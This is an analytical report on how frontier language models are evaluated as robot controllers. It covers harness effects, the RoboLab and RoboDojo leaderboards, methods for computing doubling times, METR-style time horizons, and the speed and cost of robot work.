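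*SEAR* (2026) separates the effect of a stored library from that of a longer session. It compares the best of three 40-minute attempts with one 120-minute session, then adds the library to the long session. For DeepSeek-v4-flash, the library raised the score from 26.6 to 30.7 on 58 RoboLab tasks. Someone who compared only a short attempt with a long session that used the library could easily have overestimated this modest gain.

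### Which kinds of command suit a frontier model

*Embo-Harness* (Wu et al., November 2026) shows how much a model can rely on the harness even when it appears to control every joint. When asked for joint angles, GPT-6 Astra usually wrote code to calculate them from a gripper position. When it wasn't allowed to do this, its success rate fell from 43.3% to 20.0%. The table also compares other formats. Each figure covers 60 attempts, so differences of a few points mean little.

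| What the model specified | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Joint angles, with calculation from a gripper position allowed | 43.3% |
| Joint angles, without that calculation | 20.0% |
| Changes in joint angles, with the calculation allowed | 48.3% |
| Changes in joint angles, without it | 16.7% |
| Gripper positions | 43.3% |
| Changes in gripper position | 45.0% |
| The gripper's final destination | 50.0% |
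| A gripper position eight steps ahead, with software filling in the steps | 58.3% |
| All eight steps | 40.0% |

The pattern suggests that Astra is better at deciding where the gripper should go than at working out how the arm gets there. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute its success mainly to spatial perception. When they separately tested how well it estimates the positions of objects, its average error fell from 14 cm at medium reasoning effort to 9 cm at extra-high effort. In failed grasps, the gripper was about 11 cm from the target on average. These results fit their explanation but don't prove it, because more reasoning could improve both perception and the choice of movements.

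Wu and colleagues raised Astra's success rate on 20 RoboLab tasks from 43.3% to 90% by making the changes described earlier one at a time, before they added any pretrained policy. One change was to have Astra reason more, and some testers would credit the model for any gain from that. They also chose each setting by its score on these 20 tasks, so some of the gain may be luck. The result on all 120 tasks, 83.3%, is a better guide, although it comes from the developers and from a version in which Astra refined a VLA's proposals.

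On a real arm, the starting harness succeeded in 7 of 20 trials and the final one in 15 of 20, again with the same model. A team that had tested an older model with the starting harness and Astra with the final one could have mistaken all of this improvement for progress between releases.

### Code-writing agents against π0.5

Comparisons between frontier models and specialised robot models also depend on the harness. Fu and colleagues compared CaP-Agent0 with π0.5 on 30 tasks from LIBERO-PRO, a version of the LIBERO benchmark that swaps the positions of objects or changes the instruction to name a different object. With swapped positions, π0.5 succeeded in an average of 25% of trials and CaP-Agent0 in 20%. With changed instructions, π0.5 almost always failed, while CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 16% of trials. Overall, CaP-Agent0 succeeded in 18% of trials and π0.5 in 13%.

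That lead is uncertain because Bagherieh and colleagues report a score of 34.9% for π0.5 on LIBERO-PRO, almost three times as high. If their figure is right, π0.5 beat CaP-Agent0 comfortably.

AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon scored 95.2% on the same benchmark. The rise from 18% took less than a year, but both the models and the harness changed. To measure how much each contributed, someone would have to run Gemini 4 Argon in CaP-Agent0 and one of the older models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, in AMP1.

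### GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo

*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, with 50 trials of each. Astra chose gripper positions from camera images and succeeded in 22.48% of trials, more than any of the 40 pretrained policies on the public leaderboard. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.88% in the same harness. This is strong evidence that Astra is better at direct control, but GPT-5.5 might do better in another harness. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, also performed very poorly until Ge and colleagues gave it tools.

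Astra's lead over the best policy, DM0.5, was only three points, and the two had very different strengths.

| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation, including rearranged scenes | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
| Long sequences | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions in words or images | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

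Astra has a higher average score than every robot model, but the average is a poor guide to any particular job. Astra pushed a T-shaped block into place in 60% of trials, while no policy reached 1%, but it built a tower in only 2%, against 79% for the best policy. The average also depends on which tasks are included, because each kind of task gets equal weight. Without the open-ended instructions, DM0.5 would have led Astra, 23.7% to 20.4%.

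Some of Astra's weaknesses came from the harness. *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026) tested the same model on RoboDojo in a new harness, PyRUA-Lean. Success at covering blocks rose from 46% to 100%, and at picking an object off a moving conveyor from 4% to 34%. Zhang and colleagues had used the conveyor task as an example of Astra's limits with moving objects. Other weaknesses largely remained. Success at filling a pen holder rose only from 0% to 14%, compared with 42% for the best entry on the leaderboard.

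As mentioned earlier, Zhang and colleagues stopped testing on real arms after Astra damaged them. Astra succeeded completely in one of the 33 trials they kept, in which it stacked some bowls. The sample is too small and selective to estimate Astra's reliability, and Astra has done far better with other harnesses. Still, the trials show that ranking first in a simulator is little evidence that a model is safe to connect to a real arm.

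The lead on the RoboDojo leaderboard also changed quickly. By 6 November, an entry called Q0-Preview had reached 68.9%, according to Bagherieh and colleagues.

### The RoboLab leaderboard

*RoboLab* (2026) describes 120 tasks that test whether a robot can recognise objects, follow instructions about how those objects relate to one another, and carry out procedures such as stacking. In November 2026, language-model agents held the top two places on NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard. The table shows the first four entries, with π0.5 for comparison.

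| Entry | Success rate | Trials | What controls the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 3,000 | A frontier model that the leaderboard doesn't name |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | 1,200 | GPT-6 Astra |
| Lakeside | 51.0% | 3,000 | A pretrained policy |
| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | 1,200 | A VLA |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 1,200 | A VLA |

The leaderboard lists harnesses rather than the models inside them. Bagherieh and colleagues report 85.6% for AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon and 82.8% with Opus 5.5, so the top entry probably used Argon. The model behind SenseNova-RoboRSI is also known only from other papers. Tracking releases through this leaderboard therefore requires looking up each model. The 29-point gap between the first two places does not measure Argon's lead over Astra, which has scored 83.3% in Wu and colleagues' harness.

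It is unclear who verified the two agents' scores. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, written when NVIDIA's own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy was in first place, says that NVIDIA staff ran every evaluation and that teams could not submit their own runs. The leaderboard later accepted submissions, but NVIDIA has paused them while it revises the process. The leaderboard doesn't state who ran each entry's trials, and until it does, the agents' results are best treated as claims by their developers.

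Trials on real robots give some support to the RoboLab scores. In Bagherieh and colleagues' trials, the pretrained policy FLUX 3 Action succeeded 45.4% of the time and π0.5 27.8%, close to their RoboLab scores of 42.9% and 28.0%. AMP1 was again far ahead of both, but its own developers ran the trials, so the results are not independent verification of its score.

RoboLab also has little room left to measure progress. On the 95 tasks without known faults in the objects or the scoring, AMP1 with Gemini 4 Argon succeeds 96.2% of the time, so even a much better model could gain at most 3.8 points.

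### What makes these comparisons unfair

Extra sensors can favour the frontier model. AMP1 uses depth readings and camera calibration, while most pretrained policies on the RoboLab leaderboard use ordinary camera images. The extra sensor data doesn't explain AMP1's lead, since Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% with images alone, but it could easily decide a closer comparison. Zhang and colleagues also gave the language models a similar advantage in text, a description of each task and its scoring stages, and did not rerun the 40 policies with equivalent information.

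Frontier models also benefit when a test doesn't count thinking time. In Zhang and colleagues' test, a trial ended after 100 calls to the model or a set number of simulator steps, however long the model took to respond. Such rules give no advantage to pretrained policies, which are built to respond quickly. As the earlier test with a running clock showed, pausing the simulation can hide a large loss of performance. NVIDIA's leaderboard lists gripper speed, and AMP1's is the highest at about 8 cm per second. But gripper speed doesn't show how long the model spends reasoning, which took up 211 of the 280 seconds in an average successful real-world trial of AMP1.

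Training on the test tasks gives the pretrained policies an advantage. The version of π0.5 released for RoboDojo was trained further on RoboDojo's tasks, according to *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*. Ge and colleagues report from the RoboDojo leaderboard that pretrained policies typically kept 12–16% of their success when the layouts were randomised, while Astra kept 87%. A comparison on familiar layouts would therefore favour the policies, and one on random layouts is more relevant to a robot that will work in a new room.

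Some LIBERO tasks don't specify which side of the stove counts as the front or how far a drawer must open. A policy can learn the scoring code's conventions from demonstrations that passed it, while a frontier model has to guess. When Bagherieh and colleagues reviewed AMP1's failures on these tasks, they found that a person might have made many of the same interpretations.

A harness that adds a pretrained policy may differ from direct control in other ways too. *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench* (2026) compares direct control with a harness that can call such a policy, but that harness also lets the model request a demonstration of the task. Any gain could come from the policy or the demonstration. A fair test would offer the demonstration in both conditions.

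An entry with few evaluations can reach the top by luck. RoboArena, a leaderboard for real robots, relies on volunteers to compare pairs of policies. Some teams did not complete their assigned evaluations, and the leaderboard now marks entries with few results. One marked entry, a VLA from the Chinese start-up Spirit, was competing for first place. On RoboLab, the score of an entry with 1,200 trials is uncertain by up to about three points either way, so the order of Lakeside and BiMind v0.5 could be due to chance.

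### When the harness improves between two releases

What a tester may conclude depends on which combinations of model and harness they were able to run.

| Combinations tested | What they show |
|---|---|
| Old model in old harness, new model in new harness | Whether the whole system improved, with no way to divide the credit |
| Both models in the old harness | The model's gain there, which may be too low if the harness prevents the new model from using its strengths |
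| Both models in the new harness | The model's gain there, which may be too high if the developers tuned the harness on the new model |
| New model in both harnesses | The harness's contribution for that model, but nothing about progress between releases |
| All four | The model's gain, the harness's gain and the interaction |

Running the old model is most urgent, because its developer may withdraw it. DeepSeek retired DeepSeek-v4-flash during the *SEAR* tests, so the model's RoboLab results cover only 58 of the 120 tasks. A tester who expects to change harness should therefore run the current model in the new harness before the next release. If the old model is already unavailable, running the new one in both harnesses at least shows how much the harness affects the new model's results.

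A better harness can also change our estimates of older models' abilities. If Opus 4.5 scored 60% in a future harness, the model would not have improved, but we would have learned that 35.2% was too low an estimate. Each score is evidence of what a model can do with a particular harness, and a failure is only weak evidence that the model can't do the task at all.

It makes sense to track two series over time. One uses a simple harness that never changes, so that models are compared under the same conditions. The other uses the best harness available for each model at the time, to show what people could get a robot to do. If only the second series rises, the software around the models has probably improved, although the fixed harness may also have become too restrictive to show what newer models can do.

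## Calculating a rate of progress from successive releases

A tester who has run several releases under the same conditions can fit a trend to the scores and calculate a doubling time, which is how long the measured quantity takes to double on that trend. The arithmetic is short, but it is harder to decide which models to include, which date to give each one, and how far ahead to trust the trend.

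### From scores to a doubling time

1. List every tested model by release date, with its score.
2. Mark which models the public could use, and from what date.
3. Keep only the record-setting models, those that scored above every model released before them or at the same time.
4. Take the natural logarithm of each remaining score and fit a straight line to the logarithms against the release dates.
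5. Divide ln 2 (about 0.693) by the slope of the line, b. The result is the doubling time.

Step 4 uses logarithms because the logarithm of a quantity that grows by the same percentage every day forms a straight line over time. If b is 0.01 per day, the score grows by about 1% a day and doubles in about 69 days.

Keeping only record scores prevents smaller, cheaper models released later from pulling the trend line down. But when several models are about equally good, the highest score is usually partly due to luck, so record scores tend to be slightly too high.

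With only two scores, the doubling time is the number of days between them times ln 2, divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the scores. This shortcut can be badly wrong. In Robocurve's tests of real robot arms, the highest number of sub-tasks completed per hour rose from 12.4 to 54.4 in 57 days. Those two figures give a doubling time of 27 days, but *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* reports 45.4 days from a line through all four records.

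### Which models count, and from what date

Epoch AI's table of models is a good template for step 2. It shows whether each model is available through an API (a connection that lets other software send it requests), only through a hosted product, as downloadable weights, or not at all. A robot test normally needs an API or the weights.

The table also shows how easily a tester can pick the wrong date. OpenAI's o3 has a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. The 117 days between them are longer than the period Robocurve's trend covers. Dates in model identifiers are also unreliable. Claude Opus 4.5's identifier contains the date 1 November 2025, but the model came out on 24 November.

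Including unreleased models can change the calculated rate. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving than before. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 times, while METR's figure was 1.9 because it included models that were not yet public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator thezvi concedes that with public models alone, someone could still argue that the pace had not changed apart from one jump.

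Outsiders can't check a trend that depends on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A sensible rule is to calculate the main trend from public models only, dating each from the first day the public could use it, and to put unreleased models in a separate series. Without that rule, a developer could appear to speed up by disclosing its internal results earlier.

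### Robocurve's 53.9 days

Robocurve applied this method to its nine models, treating each combination of model and settings as a separate entry. The slope was about 0.0129 per day, or 1.3% daily growth, which gives the doubling time of 53.9 days for July to October 2026.

The researchers estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, creating 20,000 artificial versions of their results. For each version, they drew 20 scores at random from the 20 real ones for each model configuration and task, allowing repeats, then found the records again and refitted the line. The doubling time was between 36.1 and 59.5 days in 95% of the versions. They also left out each record in turn, which gave doubling times between 44.3 and 61.1 days.

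The bootstrap doubling times form two groups, one centred on about 42 days and the other on about 53, because two models nearly tied. Gemini 4 Argon scored only 0.13 points more than Claude Opus 5.5 at extra-high reasoning effort, and it came out later. In 45% of the bootstrap samples, Argon still set a record, adding a later point at almost the same height, which flattened the line and lengthened the doubling time. In the other 55%, Argon scored too low to set a record and dropped out of the fit, leaving a steeper line through records that ended on 22 September.

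A difference of 0.13 points is less than one sub-task adds to the average. Each average covers 120 trials, and an object in the safe is worth 25 points in one trial, so one extra object adds 0.21 points. If Opus 5.5 had put one more object in the safe across its 120 trials, Argon would not have set a record and the published doubling time would have been roughly ten days shorter.

Robocurve's headline figure is therefore in the slightly less common of the two groups. The middle of the interval, about 48 days, is probably less likely than either 42 or 53 days. When one near-tie affects the estimate this much, it is clearer to report both estimates and name the model responsible.

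The interval also reflects only chance variation in the trials. Every artificial version used the same six tasks, so the range of 36.1 to 59.5 days doesn't show how the rate would change with six different tasks. Recalculating the rate with one task left out at a time would give some idea.

### Why the exponential has to break

If the score keeps doubling every 53.9 days from the last record of 48%, it will reach 100% in about 57 days. Scores can't exceed 100%, so the exponential trend must break by then, even if the models keep improving as fast as before.

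One alternative is to fit the line to the log-odds of the score. The odds are p / (1 − p), where p is the score, so they are 1 at a score of 50%, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. If the log-odds rise in a straight line, the score rises fastest around 50% and then flattens as it approaches 100%.

Robocurve plotted its earlier records without printing most of their scores, so the comparison below uses points on its fitted line. The earliest model with a stated date, GPT-5.6 Sol, came out on 9 July. Assuming the line reached 48% about twelve weeks later, it was at about 16% on that date. The log-odds rose from −1.64 to −0.08 over those 84 days, so the odds doubled about every 37 days.

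The last column uses a maximum of 83% in place of 100%, on the assumption that the bottle task stays out of reach.

| Days after the last record | Exponential | Log-odds | Log-odds with a maximum of 83% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 48% | 48% |
| 30 | 71% | 62% | 60% |
| 57 | 100% | 73% | 68% |
| 90 | 153% | 83% | 75% |
| 180 | 486% | 96% | 82% |

During the twelve weeks before the last record, the exponential and the ordinary log-odds curve never differ by more than about two points. Robocurve's 120 trials per configuration are too few to distinguish them, but their forecasts for two months after the record are 27 points apart. How well each curve fits past scores is therefore a poor guide to which one to extrapolate. The log-odds curve is preferable because its forecasts, unlike the exponential's, cannot exceed 100%.

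Extrapolating a fitted curve is still a guess about the future. An average over six tasks can hide one that the models have almost mastered and another on which they have made no progress. These need different curves, so a tester with enough trials should fit each task separately. Log-odds are undefined at exactly 0% or 100%. A common correction adds half a success and half a failure to the results, so that 0 successes in 20 trials becomes 0.5 in 21.

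### A slower rate from Embody

Embody's headline score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 1.76 doublings. Opus 4 came out on 22 May 2025. Mythos Preview is harder to date, but METR added an early version to its chart on 8 May 2026. Using that date gives a doubling time of 200 days, and dating the model a month earlier gives 183. The doubling time is therefore a little over six months, but this figure is based on only two data points and has no error estimate.

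The rate is much faster on RoboDojo, the benchmark from which Robocurve took its tasks. The table uses Zhang and colleagues' simulation results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which were released 134 days apart.

| Test | Change in score | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo in simulation, two OpenAI models | 0.88% to 22.48% | April to September 2026 | 29 days |
| Robocurve, records from all developers | Fitted line | July to October 2026 | 53.9 days |
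| Embody, two Anthropic models | 0.115 to 0.389 | May 2025 to spring 2026 | About 190 days |

Part of the difference may be real, because progress may have been faster in the summer of 2026. The Embody period ended before GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 came out, and those models were much better than earlier ones at direct control of robot arms.

The tests also measure different abilities. Embody averages scores across several robots and control interfaces, including a humanoid that no model could get to stand up. Tasks on which every model scores zero lower the average and slow its growth. Robocurve used one pair of arms and one interface, and gave credit for partial progress. Berman and colleagues found that improvements between generations were most consistent when a pretrained policy or another high-level tool did part of the work, so the choice of interfaces affects the measured rate of progress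 as well as the score.

The number of doublings also depends on the starting score. GPT-5.5's score was so close to zero that almost any competent successor would have produced several doublings. Rises from 1% to 4% and from 20% to 80% are both two doublings, but the second adds 20 times as many successes.

The gap between the results remains about as large when we use log-odds. Embody's odds doubled in about 150 days, compared with 37 for Robocurve's. Each rate describes particular tasks, models and months, and nobody has a representative sample of physical work for calculating a general rate. A claim that physical AI "doubles every 54 days" also leaves out what is doubling.

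### Measuring the length of tasks

For software, METR avoids the 100% limit by measuring the length of the tasks a model can do. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

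METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time. The model's horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%. METR fits a line to the logarithm of the horizons against release dates, as in the five steps above.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish much sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, so the chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

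In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Its estimate for the period since 2023 had been 165 days with the previous tasks and testing software. Changing the test therefore shortened the estimated doubling time by about a fifth without any change in the models. Adding tasks to a robot benchmark could have the same effect.

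A task set can measure horizons only up to a certain length, though horizons themselves have no upper limit. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the task set it was using in mid-2026. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented updated results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needed judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful.

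To test how far the trend depends on METR's human times, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied the treatment of those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, although the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of more than two. We would expect this if the errors affect all tasks similarly, because doubling every horizon raises the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The check could not rule out the possibility that METR used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might change the slope.

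Equal steps in human time also aren't equally hard for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty barely changed between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

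### Why a doubled horizon is different from a doubled score

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for the company's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, doubling in seven months while the length of the tasks stayed the same.

METR's curve allows a rough conversion from changes in score to changes in task length. On its software tasks, doubling the length of a task lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6 on average. Going from 23% to 46% raises the log-odds by 1.05, equivalent to 1.75 doublings of task length. If OpenAI's tasks follow the same curve, the horizon grew by a factor of about 3.4 while the score doubled.

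This conversion changes along the scale. On the same curve, doubling from 5% to 10% corresponds to a horizon 2.4 times as long, while doubling from 48% to 96% corresponds to one about 43 times as long. Robocurve's 53.9 days and METR's 89 days therefore measure different quantities, so comparing them doesn't show that robot control is improving faster than software.

The rate also depends on the required reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that horizons on real work inside AI companies are much shorter than benchmarks suggest. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. My conversion above assumes that the curve keeps the same shape, and Naam's result is a reason to doubt that.

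### Driving, computer use and a horizon for physical tasks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon measure to nine existing benchmarks and to Tesla's driving software. In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, horizons were roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more and doubled every two to six months. For operating a computer through its screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. Inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined for OSWorld, one of the computer-use benchmarks. Robot arms have a similar problem when a model identifies the right object to grasp but puts the gripper in slightly the wrong place.

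Driving improved much more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year, or one doubling every 20 months. Driving is the only physical task in the comparison, but it is weak evidence about frontier models because Tesla's system is specialised driving software, the data end in 2025, and METR used a separate method based on the time between failures.

A time horizon measured in human working time could probably be built for some physical tasks, but it wouldn't necessarily work. METR's method depends on tasks that take people longer also being harder for the model, which isn't always the case. The length of a video, for example, hardly predicts whether a model can answer questions about it. METR excludes a benchmark from its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the task length raises the odds of failure by a factor of less than 1.28.

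Robocurve's tasks would probably fail that check. Standing up two bottles takes a person seconds, about as long as stacking some bowls, but the best models usually stacked the bowls and never stood up both bottles. Six short tasks also cover too narrow a range of human times to show a relationship.

A better test would include physical tasks that take people from a few seconds to several hours. The testers would time people remotely operating the same robot that the models control, because bare hands can do many things that a gripper can't. They would run each model several times on every task and check whether it succeeds less often on tasks that take people longer. METR lists RLBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, among the benchmarks it would like to examine in this way.

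The long tasks would have to be single pieces of work. METR doesn't count 1,000 one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, and by the same reasoning, packing 500 identical boxes isn't a long task. Assembling a machine would qualify, because a part fitted badly at the start can cause trouble an hour later. For continuous work such as patrolling a building, the average time between failures is a more natural measure, as it is for driving.

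### Errors that can look like progress

Sampling error matters most at low scores. Mythos Preview's best result in Embody's direct-control arm tests was 5.5%, or 11 successes in 200 trials, with a 95% interval of about 3.1% to 9.6%. The top of that range is three times the bottom, so chance alone could raise or lower the measured score by more than half a doubling. At a score of 50%, the same number of trials gives an interval of 43% to 57%. Some models had no successes, which is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 2%. A doubling time can't be calculated from a score of zero, because zero has no logarithm.

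Differences in reasoning settings can also look like progress. Opus 5.5 gained 10 points from extra-high effort, which equals 18 days of progress on Robocurve's fitted trend. A series should use one setting for every model or take each model's best score across the same number of settings. Matching settings by names such as "high" is imperfect because each developer decides what the names mean.

Contamination, meaning training on the test tasks or their solutions, inflates the scores of later releases most, because the benchmark has been public for longer by the time they are trained. RoboDojo has been public since July 2026, so this risk will grow for any series that uses its tasks. A tester who has kept some similar tasks private can calculate separate rates of progress for the public and private tasks. If only the public score rises, contamination is a likely explanation, although developers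 may also have legitimately trained their models on that type of task.

Selective reporting can distort the rate even when every published score is correct. On Drone-Bench, average runs reached the baseline about six months after the best runs, so comparing an old model's average with a new model's best run could overstate progress by months. METR also suspects that researchers tend to build benchmarks in areas where progress is about to be fast, which would make published trends too steep.

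Leaving out an older model can have the same effect. The first model in a series is always a record, whatever its score. Robocurve's series doesn't include Claude Fable 5, which came out on 9 June 2026, a month before GPT-5.6 Sol. Suppose Fable 5 would have scored 25%. GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 16% on the fitted line, would no longer be a record, and growth from 25% to 48% by the start of October would imply a doubling time of about 120 days. The 25% is invented, but testing Fable 5 would show whether leaving it out distorts the rate.

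Gaps in test coverage are normal. METR warns that its chart is not a complete record of the most capable models, because it has limited capacity and skips some releases. A tracking table should list the important models that nobody tested, so that readers don't mistake a missing score for a low one.

### One row of a tracking table

NVIDIA's RoboLab leaderboard lists the number of successes and trials beside each success rate, such as 2,579 of 3,000 for AMP1. Readers can use these counts to calculate the uncertainty, which here is about 1.2 percentage points either way. A tracking table should also list both counts, along with the conditions needed to repeat the test. This example uses one of Robocurve's entries.

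| Column | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Public availability | API, 22 September 2026 |
| Robot and tasks | Two YAM arms, six tasks |
| Control interface | Gripper positions, with no code |
| Harness | Inspect Robots, with the version number |
| Settings | Extra-high reasoning effort, up to 40 actions |
| Trials | 120, or 20 per task |
| Score | 48.3%, the average of the highest stage reached in each trial |
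| Uncertainty | At most about 9 points either way, from luck in the trials |
| Complete successes | At least 14 of 20 for the bowls, 0 of 20 for the bottles |
| Other settings tested | High reasoning effort (38.2%) and medium |
| Record-setting model | Yes, but Gemini 4 Argon later scored 0.13 points more |
| Possible contamination | Tasks public since July 2026 |
| Tester and grader | Robocurve, with GPT-6 Astra grading the footage |

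## Speed, cost and reliability needed for useful physical work

The Robot Olympics is a set of household challenges for robots, such as turning a key in a lock and spreading peanut butter. Robots beat it within months, and its designer told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what a simple gripper and a camera could do. But Physical Intelligence's robots succeeded in only about 52% of their attempts, according to Rivière and Denain. At that success rate, a person would have to check the robot's work every time.

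One success shows that a robot can do a task. Before handing the task over, a person also needs to know four other things, which Rivière and Denain assess for robots of every kind:

- Speed, relative to a person doing the same task.
- Cost per completed task, which is all the spending, including on failed attempts, divided by the number of tasks finished.
- Reliability, the share of attempts that succeed under working conditions.
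- Transfer to unfamiliar objects and places.

### The gap in control speed

According to the earlier figures from Berman and colleagues, a legged robot needs 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Models without extended reasoning produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They were 200 to 400 times too slow, so their speed would have to double about eight times to close the gap.

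Developers now sell faster service, but it closes little of this gap. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* reports that in Robocurve's tests with real robot arms, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort completed 31.5 sub-tasks an hour, and 54.4 with OpenAI's "ultrafast" service, or 1.7 times as many. The model's responses may have sped up by more than that, because the arms' movements take up part of each hour, but they are very unlikely to have become 200 times faster.

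Whether the gap between a model's commands matters depends on how long the robot can safely wait. A model that chooses every movement can't react fast enough to keep a robot dog on its feet or catch a falling cup. It also can't safely steer a delivery robot at a normal speed of about 7 km/h, because the robot would travel 5 to 10 metres between commands. A vehicle moving at 10 centimetres a second would travel only 25 to 50 centimetres, and it could stop whenever it needed a new command.

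A fixed arm can usually wait for the model too. Berman and colleagues think a stationary arm controlled by a language model is already plausible in laboratory automation and light manufacturing. But some arm tasks have deadlines, such as cooking, where food can burn while the model computes.

### Letting a frontier model teach or instruct a faster policy

One way around the gap is to have a small, fast network move the robot while the frontier model trains or instructs that network. Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026) tried both methods on real hardware in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, where they call the small network a local policy.

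The first test was whether frontier models could produce demonstrations for the policy to learn from. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra each got five human demonstrations of four tasks, then ten attempts per task of up to an hour each. Astra stacked cups in 8 of 10 attempts, and Fable 5 succeeded in 6 of 10 at a claw-machine task. Closing a lid was much harder. Astra succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Fable 5 in none.

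The researchers then added short recordings of corrections, such as a person nudging the gripper into alignment before picking up a cube. With these, Astra closed the lid in 5 of 10 attempts, and Fable 5 did so in 2 of 10. The examples of successful runs had apparently not taught the models enough about recovering from small errors.

Many of Astra's demonstrations took tens of minutes to make, and some took more than 100 minutes. They became cheaper when Astra could reuse parts of its earlier successes. For stacking cups, the API cost fell from about $18 for the second successful demonstration to $7 for the third. These figures leave out failed attempts, so the full cost of the training data was higher.

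For each task, the researchers further trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations by humans and 20 by Astra. The resulting policies succeeded in 41 of 80 attempts, as many as policies trained on 40 human demonstrations. This suggests that Astra can supply half of the training data, which would reduce the teleoperation people have to do. Measuring how much Astra's demonstrations contributed would also require testing a policy trained on only the 20 human demonstrations.

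When Astra also gave the local policy instructions during the task, the pair succeeded in 52 of 80 attempts. That is 14 percentage points better than the policy alone, but the margin of error is about 15 points, so the difference could be due to chance. The pair was more clearly faster than Astra controlling the robot by itself, with successful attempts taking roughly 40–60% less time. Folding a cloth took 16.3 minutes instead of 31.4, with a success rate of 55% either way.

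The arrangement works only if the policy interprets its instructions correctly. Kim and colleagues therefore labelled the same recordings in several wordings and at several levels of detail, from "reach for the apple" to the whole task of filling a fruit bowl. Policies trained on all these labels did best on two simulated household benchmarks. On the harder one, BEHAVIOR-1K, robots finished tasks so rarely that the researchers scored partial progress instead.

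A tester could use this method to compare releases. Each new frontier model would produce the same number of demonstrations, and the tester would train an identical local policy on each model's set. A better policy would be evidence that the model produces better demonstrations, even if it were still too slow to control the robot.

### What an hour of robot work costs

Robocurve calculated speed and cost per sub-task from all the time and API fees its trials used, including those spent on failures. The best speed rose by a factor of 4.4, from 12.4 to 54.4 sub-tasks an hour. Over nearly the same period, from 9 July to early September 2026, the lowest cost per sub-task fell by a factor of 6.2, from $2.36 to $0.38. On a fitted trend, the lowest cost halved every 23.2 days, but that trend is based on only three records, and the researchers call it exploratory.

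GPT-5.6 Sol set both starting figures, but different models set the later records. The fastest configuration was also the most expensive. The table compares several configurations with a person paid an assumed wage of $22.88 an hour. El Español's *El muro de los costes* (2026) gives this as the average pay for US workers in jobs highly exposed to robots. The last column shows how long that person could spend on one sub-task before their pay equalled the model's API fee.

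| Model, at high reasoning effort | Sub-tasks per hour | API cost per sub-task | API cost per hour | Break-even time for a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.4 | $2.36 | $29 | 6.2 min |
| GPT-6 Astra, ultrafast service | 54.4 | $4.51 | $245 | 11.8 min |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31.5 | $1.67 | $53 | 4.4 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35.5 | $1.22 | $43 | 3.2 min |
| Gemini 4 Argon, priority service | 7.1 | $0.97 | $7 | 2.5 min |
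| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.4 | $0.38 | $5 | 1.0 min |

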